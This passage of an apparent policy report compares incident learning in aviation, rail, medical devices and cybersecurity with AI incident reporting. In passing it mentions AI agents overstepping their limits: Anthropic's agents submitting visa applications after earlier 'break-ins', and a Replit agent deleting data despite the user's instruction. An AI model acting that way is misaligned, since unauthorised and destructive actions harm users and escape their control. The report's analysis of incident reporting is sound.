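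The flaw arises because a company's own results appear on both sides of the equation. Estimates of learning from other companies should be less affected, but other improvements over the same years still confound them.

The studies also disagree about severity. According to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Madsen and Desai's work suggests that organisations that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run. Among the airlines Haunschild and Sullivan studied, a one-point rise in the severity of past events, on a four-point scale, was associated with 2.2 more events per 100,000 departures, but among those with uniform fleets it was associated with 0.9 fewer. A severe accident may shock a company into changing, but severe accidents are also more common at badly run companies, and a regression can't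 easily separate the two effects.

### Whose failures help most

Banks provide a better test of transfer because some failures happen nearby and others far away. In *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, Kim and Miner (2007) examined whether US commercial banks were more likely to survive after other institutions had failed or nearly failed. They included failures of thrifts, which are savings institutions that mostly make home loans. Failures and near-failures in a bank's own local market helped it more than distant ones, whether the troubled institution was a bank or a thrift.

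So a company could learn more from a failure at a different kind of institution in the same town than from one at a similar institution elsewhere. A bank and a thrift in the same town lend to people who depend on the same employers and house prices, and bankers probably hear more about local failures. This fits the idea that a hospital may share the relevant context with a bank and not with another hospital.

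Another explanation is that nearby competitors get most of a failed bank's business and might then survive longer without having learned anything. An AI company could benefit in the same way from a rival's scandal.

How much companies learn from others' accidents also seems to depend on their own safety record. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railway's accident rate with its "aspiration level", roughly the rate its managers considered normal. Railways whose rate was far from that level benefited less from their own experience, and more from that of other railways, than those whose rate was close to it. A company whose AI product seems to be performing as usual may therefore be the least likely to use another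 company's postmortem.

Similar technology doesn't guarantee that companies learn from each other's failures either. The Space Review's *All things old are new again* points out that SpaceX's Falcon 1 rocket failed three times before its first success, and that some of the causes resembled those of failures in launchers that first flew decades earlier. SpaceX could have learned from the earlier failures far more cheaply than from its own.

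### Near misses that look like successes

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) followed 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines became safer after their own accidents and after those of other airlines. The improvement after other airlines' accidents is the most direct evidence of transfer in any of the airline studies. Airlines also improved after near misses, but only when the danger was obvious.

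Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents before. Otherwise they tended to treat the near miss as a success. For example, pilots had made steep, fast approaches to a short runway at Burbank without crashing before a Southwest Airlines plane made the same kind of approach in 2000 and ran off the runway.

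This is a problem for anyone who wants AI databases to include more near misses. For example, the visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted look like a nuisance on their own but more serious beside the company's earlier break-ins. Readers may ignore near misses unless editors link them to harmful cases with the same mechanism.

There are also too many near misses to investigate them all. Newswise quotes Madsen as saying that 68 per cent of commercial flights involve at least one potentially hazardous error. Even accurate counts can be interpreted in different ways. In one month, monitoring equipment at Atlanta's airport recorded 21 occasions when aircraft on the ground were within three seconds of a possible collision, while Memphis had five. But Memphis had the higher rate, with 3.0 per 10,000 encounters between aircraft compared with 0.8 in Atlanta. A high rate could mean that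 an airport is dangerous, or that its controllers are good at handling aircraft close together.

### The part that outsiders play

*My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025) looked again at US freight railways over the same period, 1975 to 2001, and found that railways learned more from other railways' accidents than from their own. That learning came largely through outside agencies, which made recommendations after particular accidents and introduced rules after finding patterns across many. Recommendations helped more than analyses did, so an instruction about what to change seems to be more useful than an account of what went wrong.

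*No Firm Is an Island* (Madsen and Desai, 2018) studied large airlines worldwide between 1981 and 2011 and found that how quickly they learned from failure depended on how strong and active the bodies that monitored them were.

These averages include many failures to act. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) describe a cycle in which US rail investigators identify a danger, the industry opposes a remedy, regulators and Congress give way, and another accident follows. In 1980, for instance, a train carrying a toxic gas derailed in Kentucky, partly because the rail was badly worn, and about 6,500 people had to leave the area. Railways may have learned much from recommendations overall while resisting the expensive ones.

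Kristina Dahlin and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found more than 50 factors that affect whether failures decline. Copenhagen Business School's *Learning from failure is harder than we think* reports that these factors fall into three categories: opportunity, willingness and ability to learn. It also reports that the three multiply, so an organisation that completely lacks one learns nothing. An incident database mainly provides opportunity. Dahlin and You-Ta Chuang's 2025 collection, *Everybody Fails but Not Everybody Learns*, also looks to differences in context to explain why studies of learning conflict, so an estimate from railways or airlines can't be assumed to apply to AI.

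### What aviation has and AI mostly lacks

When a plane crashes in the US, the NTSB investigates independently of the airline, with legal power to demand evidence, and publishes its findings. US law bars the use of the NTSB's reports in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings. In AI, the closest equivalent is METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI, which depended on the company's cooperation. For most AI incidents, the only accounts come from journalists or the company itself, and a candid postmortem by the company could become evidence against it.

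Aviation's confidential reporting system grew out of the 1974 crash of TWA flight 514 near Washington's Dulles airport, which killed 92 people. According to *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, a United Airlines flight had narrowly avoided an accident from the same cause weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the rest of the industry.

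The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs it, because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew submit reports, and NASA removes the names before publishing them in a database. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within 10 days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has penalised in the previous five years.

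ASRS warns users not to treat its report counts as rates. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports about a problem is only the minimum number of times it happened. AI databases have the same limitation, but aviation analysts can instead use NTSB records and the number of departures to find out whether flying is becoming safer.

AI has no widely used confidential reporting system like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The legal duties to report incidents in California, New York and the EU fall on companies, which report to authorities that can penalise them. An engineer who notices that an agent almost deleted a customer's data has no neutral body like NASA to tell, though some people have proposed a "safe harbour" for such reports. Copying the design of ASRS might not be enough to get companies to take part. NASA also runs a confidential system for US railways, but large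 freight railways have mostly stayed out of it, even though federal agencies believe it could make rail travel safer (Kelley, 2025).

Hundreds of airlines also fly the same few types of aircraft, with crews trained in nearly the same procedures, much as AI products now share models. A developer can update a model on its own servers for every customer at once, whereas airlines have to repair aircraft one by one. But the update won't correct the tools and permissions each customer has given the model. Models also change every few months, while an airliner can fly for decades, so a lesson about one model may be out of date before anyone has properly investigated the incident.

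Finally, the FAA can order changes, while the NTSB can only recommend them. An FAA directive binds every operator of the aircraft concerned. After the TWA crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Advice alone may not be enough, even between two airlines that fly the same rare aircraft. Haunschild and Sullivan note that British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflectors in 1995. When an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France hadn't made them.

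The EU's AI Act lets authorities require a company to correct or withdraw a dangerous system. The United States has no AI regulator with the FAA's powers, so a lot depends on what companies ask of one another, such as what Anthropic asked of its testing partners.

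## Medical device and patient safety reporting

Medicine already has much of what AI incident reporting lacks. US law requires medical device makers to report harm and dangerous malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes most of the reports and can order a company to recall a product. More than a thousand AI products have FDA authorisation, so the incident reports about them are the closest thing to a test of mandatory AI incident reporting.

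### How a report reaches the FDA

Suppose software that relays alarms from heart monitors fails to alert a nurse, and the patient dies. The hospital must report the suspected link to the manufacturer and the FDA. If the patient survives with a serious injury, the hospital normally has to tell only the manufacturer, which must then tell the FDA. If somebody notices in time, the hospital doesn't have to report anything, but a manufacturer that learns of the malfunction must report it if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* sets out these duties and puts the total at over two million reports a year. The malfunction rule covers many near misses that the EU's AI Act would leave out.

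Doctors and patients can report voluntarily, but manufacturers submit more than 95 per cent of the reports, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Manufacturers have 30 days to report after learning of an event, or five working days for certain high-risk events. Outsiders therefore learn about a device's failures almost entirely from its manufacturer.

The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the fields, which include the product, the date and place of the event, who was operating the device, and a description of what happened in both standard codes and free text. Other fields record whether the manufacturer examined the device and what remedy followed. There is no separate field for the score at which software raises an alert, or for the kinds of patients its developers tested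 it on.

FDA staff review each report with any follow-ups. If a pattern looks serious, the manufacturer may correct or withdraw the product, usually on its own initiative, and the FDA may publish a warning to hospitals. Both corrections and withdrawals count as recalls, so a software recall is often an update. The form has a space for the recall number, so readers can sometimes follow a case from complaint to remedy.

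That can take years. *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, published by CEPR, a think tank critical of the agency, recounts that Philips Respironics received thousands of reports from 2010 to 2021 about its breathing machines, which had parts that were degrading and releasing toxic material into people's lungs. Philips began its recall only in 2021.

### Missing, late and merged reports

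In 1986 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, estimated that less than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. That figure is too old to apply today, because Congress made some hospital reporting compulsory in 1990, but hospitals still left some incidents unreported. Fenske (2017) describes FDA inspections of 17 hospitals, which began in December 2015 after morcellators, a type of surgical tool, had spread uterine cancer and duodenoscopes had spread infections. Neither event had produced a matching report in the FDA's MAUDE database. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* points out that staff may not realise that a device contributed to an injury, or may not know how to report it.

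Manufacturers also report late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study that found over 1.2 million reports submitted after the legal deadline. More than 400,000 of them arrived over six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Among reports with usable dates, those about high-risk devices were late more often (22.4 per cent) than those about low-risk devices (6.9 per cent).

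For decades the FDA also let some companies bundle many events into one summary that the public couldn't see. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* reports that companies filed more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017. The FDA said it had ended that programme in 2019. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in The BMJ which found that the agency had continued summary reporting through exemptions it never made public. In 38 per cent of the summary reports, the company chose "insufficient information" as the device problem. In 11 per cent, it wrongly described the report as covering a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events from the count.

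The FDA warns readers not to use MAUDE, its database of medical device reports, to estimate how often a device causes harm, to track changes over time or to compare devices. A report doesn't establish that the device caused the event. Although the law has required reporting for decades, MAUDE has the same selection bias as AI incident databases and, like them, lacks the data on total use needed to calculate incident rates.

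The FDA has been replacing its old databases with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which launched in March 2026 and publishes reports in real time. The FDA said AEMS would replace MAUDE by the end of May, but the agency's page on device reporting still directed readers to MAUDE in late November. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the move also retires some of the codes companies use to describe events.

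### Reports about AI devices

Three studies have examined MAUDE reports on devices that use AI. The earliest, *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and Coiera, 2023), covers 266 events reported between 2015 and October 2021. Two thirds of the reports described a hazard that could have caused harm, and 16 per cent described actual harm. Most events involved a problem with the device, often with its input data. Only about 7 per cent involved a problem with how people used the device, but those events were about four times as likely to end in harm.

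Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a group of use problems with over-the-counter heart monitors. The monitors could not detect heart attacks and weren't meant to, but some people having heart attacks delayed getting help after seeing "normal sinus rhythm" on the device. The example carries over well to other products because the mechanism is simple and has little to do with the model. People take a reassuring result about one condition to mean they are healthy, and they could do the same with a skin-cancer app or a symptom checker.

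Reports are not usually this clear. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices. They judged 108 (25 per cent) to be potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (34 per cent) contained too little information to tell. An engineer who wants to learn from AI failures would therefore have to set aside most of the reports, even though some of those might have involved the AI.

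*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 63 per cent of them, and the four most-reported product types account for 82 per cent. The article's text puts the share from fewer than five devices at more than 98 per cent, which doesn't match its table. The microbe identifier and the glucose monitor aren't necessarily worse than their rivals, since their manufacturers may report more diligently.

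Facts about context were missing even more often than in reports about medical devices generally:

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Some of what the reports do contain is misleading. Companies filed two of the 943 events as deaths, but the text of neither report indicated that the device was involved. In another case, an analysis of a patient's heart scan found nothing wrong, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer, HeartFlow, filed this as an injury but traced the mistake to a human analyst. Babic and colleagues consider the injury filing a misclassification because the software hadn't failed. The report could still be a useful warning to any company whose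 software depends on human analysts, if someone there reads the description as well as the category.

Many AI failures can't be detected from a single case. If a device gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is overestimating the risk. No individual doctor sees all 100 patients, so there may be nobody who could report the problem. Babic and colleagues therefore propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on how their devices perform and on changes in where hospitals use them.

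The latest data in all three studies are from 2023, and the FDA's list of AI devices has since grown, reaching 1,357 by December 2025 (Lunde, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). More recent counts for all devices suggest the form still suits software badly. From May to September 2026, openFDA, the agency's public data service, recorded 9,388 uses of the code for a computer software problem and 14,605 uses of the code meaning that no appropriate code was available.

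### Recalls that no public report preceded

If reports gave good warning of dangerous AI devices, most recalled devices should have at least one report. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked this for 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, using MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
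|---|---|---|
| Both MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

A device that appeared in both sources was far more likely to have had a recall. Yet 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither, so a hospital that relied on these sources would have had no warning about those 22. Ren and colleagues matched records by product and company name, so they probably missed some matches. But a European notice often announces the same correction as an American recall, so some of the apparent warnings may have come with the recall or after it.

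The most commonly recorded problem, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices, concerned use, such as staff not using the software as the manufacturer expected. Recalls were more common among devices with no clinical performance study (7.8 per cent) than among those with one (2.6 per cent). MedTech Dive describes a 2025 study of 950 devices that had a similar result, and in which about 43 per cent of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Early recalls help hospitals that adopt a device later, as long as they look up its recall history.

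### One sepsis model in different hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose electronic records many US hospitals use, sells a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The FDA hadn't authorised it as a device, so the studies of MAUDE don't cover it.

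The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Epic's own documents gave figures of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.63. At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67 per cent. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

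Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. A hospital can lower the threshold to catch more cases, though this also produces more false alarms. But the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the choice of threshold can't explain the fall from Epic's figures to 0.63.

A better explanation is that the two sides measured success differently. Epic's developers defined sepsis using billing codes, whereas the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. The model also used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input. These orders predict a sepsis diagnosis very well, but a doctor who places one already suspects an infection and doesn't need an alert.

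*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) showed how much the timing of predictions matters, using about 77,000 hospital stays in Michigan. With predictions from the whole stay, the model's AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when the study counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when it counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Epic's figures and Michigan's could therefore both be accurate, but a hospital choosing the model needed to know which predictions each figure included.

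A model's performance also depends on the patients it is used on. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons et al., 2023) compared nine hospitals in one network. The sepsis model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other illnesses, which are the hospitals that most need help.

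A poor predictor can still be useful in the right clinical routine. In a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) had the Epic model's alert appear in the record and notify a pharmacist for one group. Patients in that group typically got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The trial didn't test pharmacists without the model, so they may account for much of the difference.

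Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The health news outlet STAT reported that the new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and that Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own data. Local training should improve the fit, but it makes other hospitals' experience harder to use, because two hospitals with the same product and version number may now be running models that behave differently.

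### What a report could have told the next hospital

If a Michigan doctor had reported that the model gave a low score to a patient who went into septic shock six hours later, another hospital would have learned very little. Every model misses some patients, and one missed case can't show whether a model misses 5 per cent or 67 per cent.

Even Michigan's totals would need adjusting for another hospital. About 7 per cent of the stays at Michigan involved sepsis. At a hospital where the figure was 2 per cent, 200 of every 10,000 stays would involve sepsis. If the model caught the same share of cases and raised false alarms on the same share of other patients, it would flag 66 of those 200 stays and about 1,670 others. One flagged patient in 26 would have sepsis, compared with one in eight at Michigan, so staff would probably start ignoring the alerts sooner. This calculation uses the same reweighting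 as the transport formula. It assumes that the model performs equally well at both hospitals, and Lyons and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption would often fail.

The model treats an antibiotic order as a sign of sepsis, and the next hospital could have used that fact almost unchanged. From that fact alone, a doctor anywhere could predict that some alerts would come too late, and could check by comparing the times of alerts and orders in the hospital's own records. MAUDE has no field for this fact. Researchers and journalists discovered it by studying how the model worked, which a report about one patient wouldn't have required anyone to do.

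### Whether hospital reporting makes care safer

Hospitals also run their own reporting systems, which cover everything from falls to wrong doses. In *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?*, Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies of these systems. They found some evidence that reports led to changes in procedures, but little evidence that patients' outcomes improved or that managers dealt with underlying causes. They also found no strong evidence that reporting worked better than other ways of finding problems, such as reviewing patients' records. Outcomes are hard to measure and hospitals change many things at once, so this weak evidence doesn't prove that reporting failed. But health care had by then been copying aviation for well over a decade, and a large benefit should have been easier to find.

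Macrae (2016), in *The Problem with Incident Reporting*, argues that hospitals copied the wrong part of aviation's incident reporting system. They encouraged staff to report as much as possible and treated the number of reports as an achievement, so they collected too many reports and learned too little from them. In aviation, as Macrae describes it, the main purpose of a report is to start an investigation by people with the time, expertise and independence to follow it through. An AI incident database that measures its progress by the number of entries could repeat the hospitals' mistake.

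A more thorough investigation doesn't guarantee a good remedy either. After a serious event, many hospitals do a root cause analysis, in which a team reconstructs what happened, looks for underlying causes and recommends changes. Safety specialists call a recommendation strong if it works without anyone having to remember it, such as a connector that won't fit the wrong tube. They consider training and new policies weak. By that standard, Replit's separation of its databases was a strong measure, but Lemkin's instruction to the agent was weak.

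Hibbert and colleagues (2018), in *Are Root Cause Analyses Recommendations Effective and Sustainable?*, graded 1,137 recommendations from the Australian state of Victoria and rated 8 per cent as strong, 44 per cent as medium and 48 per cent as weak. The grades reflect engineers' experience of what tends to work. Kellogg and colleagues (2017), in *Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis*, reviewed 302 root cause analyses from one US medical centre and found that training was the most common remedy and that the same types of event kept recurring. Neither study measured whether strong recommendations prevented more harm than weak ones. Weak recommendations may be common because they are easier to carry out, since a hospital can email a reminder tomorrow but may need a new supplier to get a different connector.

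A later review, *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (Martin-Delgado et al., 2020), concluded that the method helps hospitals find causes but does not help them put effective preventive measures in place. In 2022 England's National Health Service introduced a framework that no longer requires a root cause analysis of every serious incident, so hospitals can concentrate on the incidents they expect to learn most from.

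### Hazards too rare for a trial

Averages like these may understate the value of reporting, because its greatest benefit could come from a few discoveries. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* notes that pre-launch trials enrol relatively small, carefully selected groups of patients. If a device causes a fatal illness in one of every 10,000 patients, a trial of 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of including even one case. Once two million people have the device, there will be about 200 cases, and somebody may link them to the device.

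In 2011, for example, the FDA warned of a possible link between breast implants and anaplastic large cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of the immune system, based on about 60 cases worldwide among an estimated five to ten million women with implants. As more reports arrived, the agency's count rose to 573 cases and 33 deaths by July 2019. Of those cases, 481 involved Allergan implants, and the company recalled its textured implants worldwide at the FDA's request.

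Reporting succeeded here even though many cases must have gone unreported. The disease was so unusual that a few dozen cases were enough to raise suspicion, and the reports recorded the make of the implant, the only context that mattered. Some AI failures are just as distinctive, such as an invented drug habit in a patient's notes, but a scanner that misses slightly more tumours in older women would not produce such distinctive cases.

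## Cybersecurity incident and vulnerability sharing

Cybersecurity has a worldwide system of warnings that, like the breast implant reports, identify the faulty product. A vulnerability record describes a flaw in particular versions of a product, so anyone who uses one of those versions can check for the flaw and fix it. Organisations also share incident reports, which describe how one of them was harmed, but much less freely, and it is much harder to show that these reports protect anyone else.

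### How a warning about Heartbleed spread

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the main public list of software flaws. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs it with government money, and hundreds of software companies and other organisations can issue its identifiers.

In spring 2014, researchers at Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon separately found a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. The flaw, nicknamed Heartbleed, was a missing check that let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory, which might include passwords and encryption keys. It affected versions 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f. On 7 April, OpenSSL's developers released a fixed version, 1.0.1g, and the flaw became public as CVE-2014-0160.

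An administrator had to look up a version number, install the new version, and replace any keys and passwords that might have leaked. These steps were the same for a bank's server and a bakery's because both ran the same flawed code. In terms of the transport formula, hardly any variable z changed how well the repair worked.

*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Li, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimated that 24 to 55 per cent of popular encrypted sites were initially vulnerable, and that about 3 per cent still were almost two months later. About three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, the researchers emailed the operators of a randomly chosen half of the servers that remained vulnerable. Over the next eight days, 39.5 per cent of the notified group patched their servers, compared with 26.8 per cent of the others. The direct warning raised patching by nearly half, even though Heartbleed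 had been in the newspapers for weeks. But most of the notified group still had not patched, and the experiment did not measure break-ins.

Heartbleed's severity score carried over less well than the version numbers of the affected software. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, according to how easily an attacker could use them and how much damage would follow. Heartbleed scored only 5.0, or "medium", under the version in use in 2014, and 7.5 under a later version. Neither score reflects whether a particular server's memory holds customers' passwords or only public information, so even in this very favourable case the reader has to supply some of the context.

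### Classes of weakness

People can learn little more from a CVE record once everyone has upgraded. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is meant to stay useful longer. It sorts flaws into more than 900 types. Heartbleed is an "out-of-bounds read", in which a program reads memory beyond the part it should. A programmer who has never used OpenSSL can check new code for that type of mistake, or choose a programming language that prevents it automatically.

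CWE entries are a good example of what Pawson and Tilley call middle range. They leave out the product, the company and the victim, but keep a mechanism that people can test for. AI databases have nothing quite like them, since a label such as "hallucination" doesn't identify a design flaw in the system.

A class of software vulnerability can persist for decades even when it is well described. SQL injection, in which a database runs a user's input as a command, has been publicly known since 1998, and programmers have a dependable way to prevent it. Yet in 2024 US agencies were still urging software makers to eliminate it. The lesson and an inexpensive repair were both available, as they were for the DC-10's slats.

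### A database that can't keep up

A CVE record may contain little more than an identifier and a short description. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds details such as a severity score and the affected products. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026), the database takes in each new record within about an hour, and analysts then add the details by hand.

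Analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) have been falling behind since early 2024. NIST (2026) reports that vulnerability submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Its staff completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but the backlog still grew. NIST's Harold Booth said, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

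In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every software flaw it lists. According to *TrapDoor*, a blog post by the security company Prismor, NIST now prioritises three groups: flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software. NIST still lists the rest but doesn't plan to analyse them soon, and it moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

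The number of new vulnerability records has since risen sharply. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new records for 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for the whole of 2025. At its record pace of 2025, NIST would complete well under half of the 2026 records. VulnCheck thinks that people searching for flaws with AI account for most of the increase. Another cause, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, is that more organisations can now issue identifiers. A rising count therefore doesn't prove that software is getting worse.

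Records also vary more than they used to. NIST no longer routinely gives its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the record has already given one. That organisation is often the company that made the faulty product, so the only severity rating for a flaw may come from the company responsible for it. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) warns that the quality and depth of data from submitters vary.

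VulnCheck estimates that attackers use about 1.4 per cent of these flaws, which would be about 1,400 this year. Google counted only 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited from January to August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The two companies must be using very different definitions or sources, but both figures suggest that most flaws will never be exploited, so readers need help finding the few that will.

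Publishing a flaw lets administrators patch their systems, but it can also help attackers target those who are slower to do so. Google's researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study published patches and work out how to exploit systems that don't have them yet.

The CVE list nearly lost its funding in April 2025, before the government extended MITRE's contract at the last moment. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to protect the programme by writing into law the role of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. An AI incident database that wants to be as useful as the NVD once was would need steady funding for analysts, because making sense of reports costs far more than collecting them.

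### Why breaches are not investigated like air crashes

US industries began setting up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) in the late 1990s so that competitors could warn one another about attacks. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies all have them. Members mostly exchange indicators, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses. A bank can block an address within hours of receiving it. But the attacker can change addresses, and the bank can't tell from the indicator why the first bank's defences failed.

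The arrangements that support these centres are fragile. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share indicators, was close to expiring in November 2026. State and local governments have their own centre, and SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that these governments are taking on more of their own defence after changes in federal support.

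An airline can't hide a plane crash, but a company that suffers a breach may be the only one that knows about it, and it owns the evidence its customers could use to sue. Drawing on a workshop about adapting aviation's safety system to cybersecurity, Knake, Shostack and Wheeler (2021) concluded in *Learning from Cyber Incidents* that investigations by the company itself, or by a firm it hires, are no substitute for independent ones, and that companies were unlikely to cooperate fully if cooperation were voluntary. They also recommended separating fact-finding from determining fault, as the NTSB does, and collecting reports of near misses.

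Lawyers have made the problem worse. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed people who work on breaches and found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a final report or recommend improvements, because a court might later order the company to hand these over. The lesson may then not reach even the attacked company's own engineers.

For three years the United States had something closer to aviation's model. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, brought together officials and industry experts to review major incidents. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, recalls that the Board's review of the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service found the company's security culture "inadequate" and noted that a customer, not Microsoft, had detected the theft of a crucial key. Microsoft promised to build the Board's recommendations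 into its security programme. The Board also advised other cloud companies, but it could not make them follow its advice, and it had no power to compel evidence.

The Trump administration disbanded the Board in January 2025, while it was investigating the Chinese intrusion known as Salt Typhoon, and Rosenzweig reports no replacement. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the air traffic system within days of one another in November 2026, no independent body existed to establish whether they had anything in common, so the public had to rely on each organisation's own explanation.

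Mandatory reporting has also been delayed. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require companies in essential industries to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The requirement takes effect only when CISA issues a final rule, and the agency has missed its legal deadline. According to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and which companies it would cover was still an open question. The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

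CISA's voluntary reporting form now has space for the techniques an attacker used, as listed in MITRE's public ATT&CK catalogue. This should make it easier to recognise the same mechanism in two reports. But CIRCIA mainly provides for publishing combined, anonymous findings, so an engineer at another company may learn that a technique is becoming common without seeing how it got past a particular company's defences.

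Some evidence suggests that disclosure reduces harm. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared US states before and after they required companies to tell people about stolen data, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6 per cent. That drop may have come from victims watching their accounts once they knew, rather than from other companies learning from the breaches. Nobody appears to have run an experiment like the Heartbleed one to test whether ISAC members suffer fewer breaches. Simply comparing members with non-members wouldn't settle the question, because companies that join probably already take security more seriously, and the ISAC's warnings may help them notice breaches that others miss.

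### What AI has copied so far

CVE partly inspired the AI Incident Database, according to Paeth and colleagues, but the database records harmful events rather than flaws in specific versions. The nearest AI counterpart to CVE is the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's public site. They add that AVID focuses on how developers build a system and doesn't currently cover its deployment. That would exclude much of what made the Replit deletion possible.

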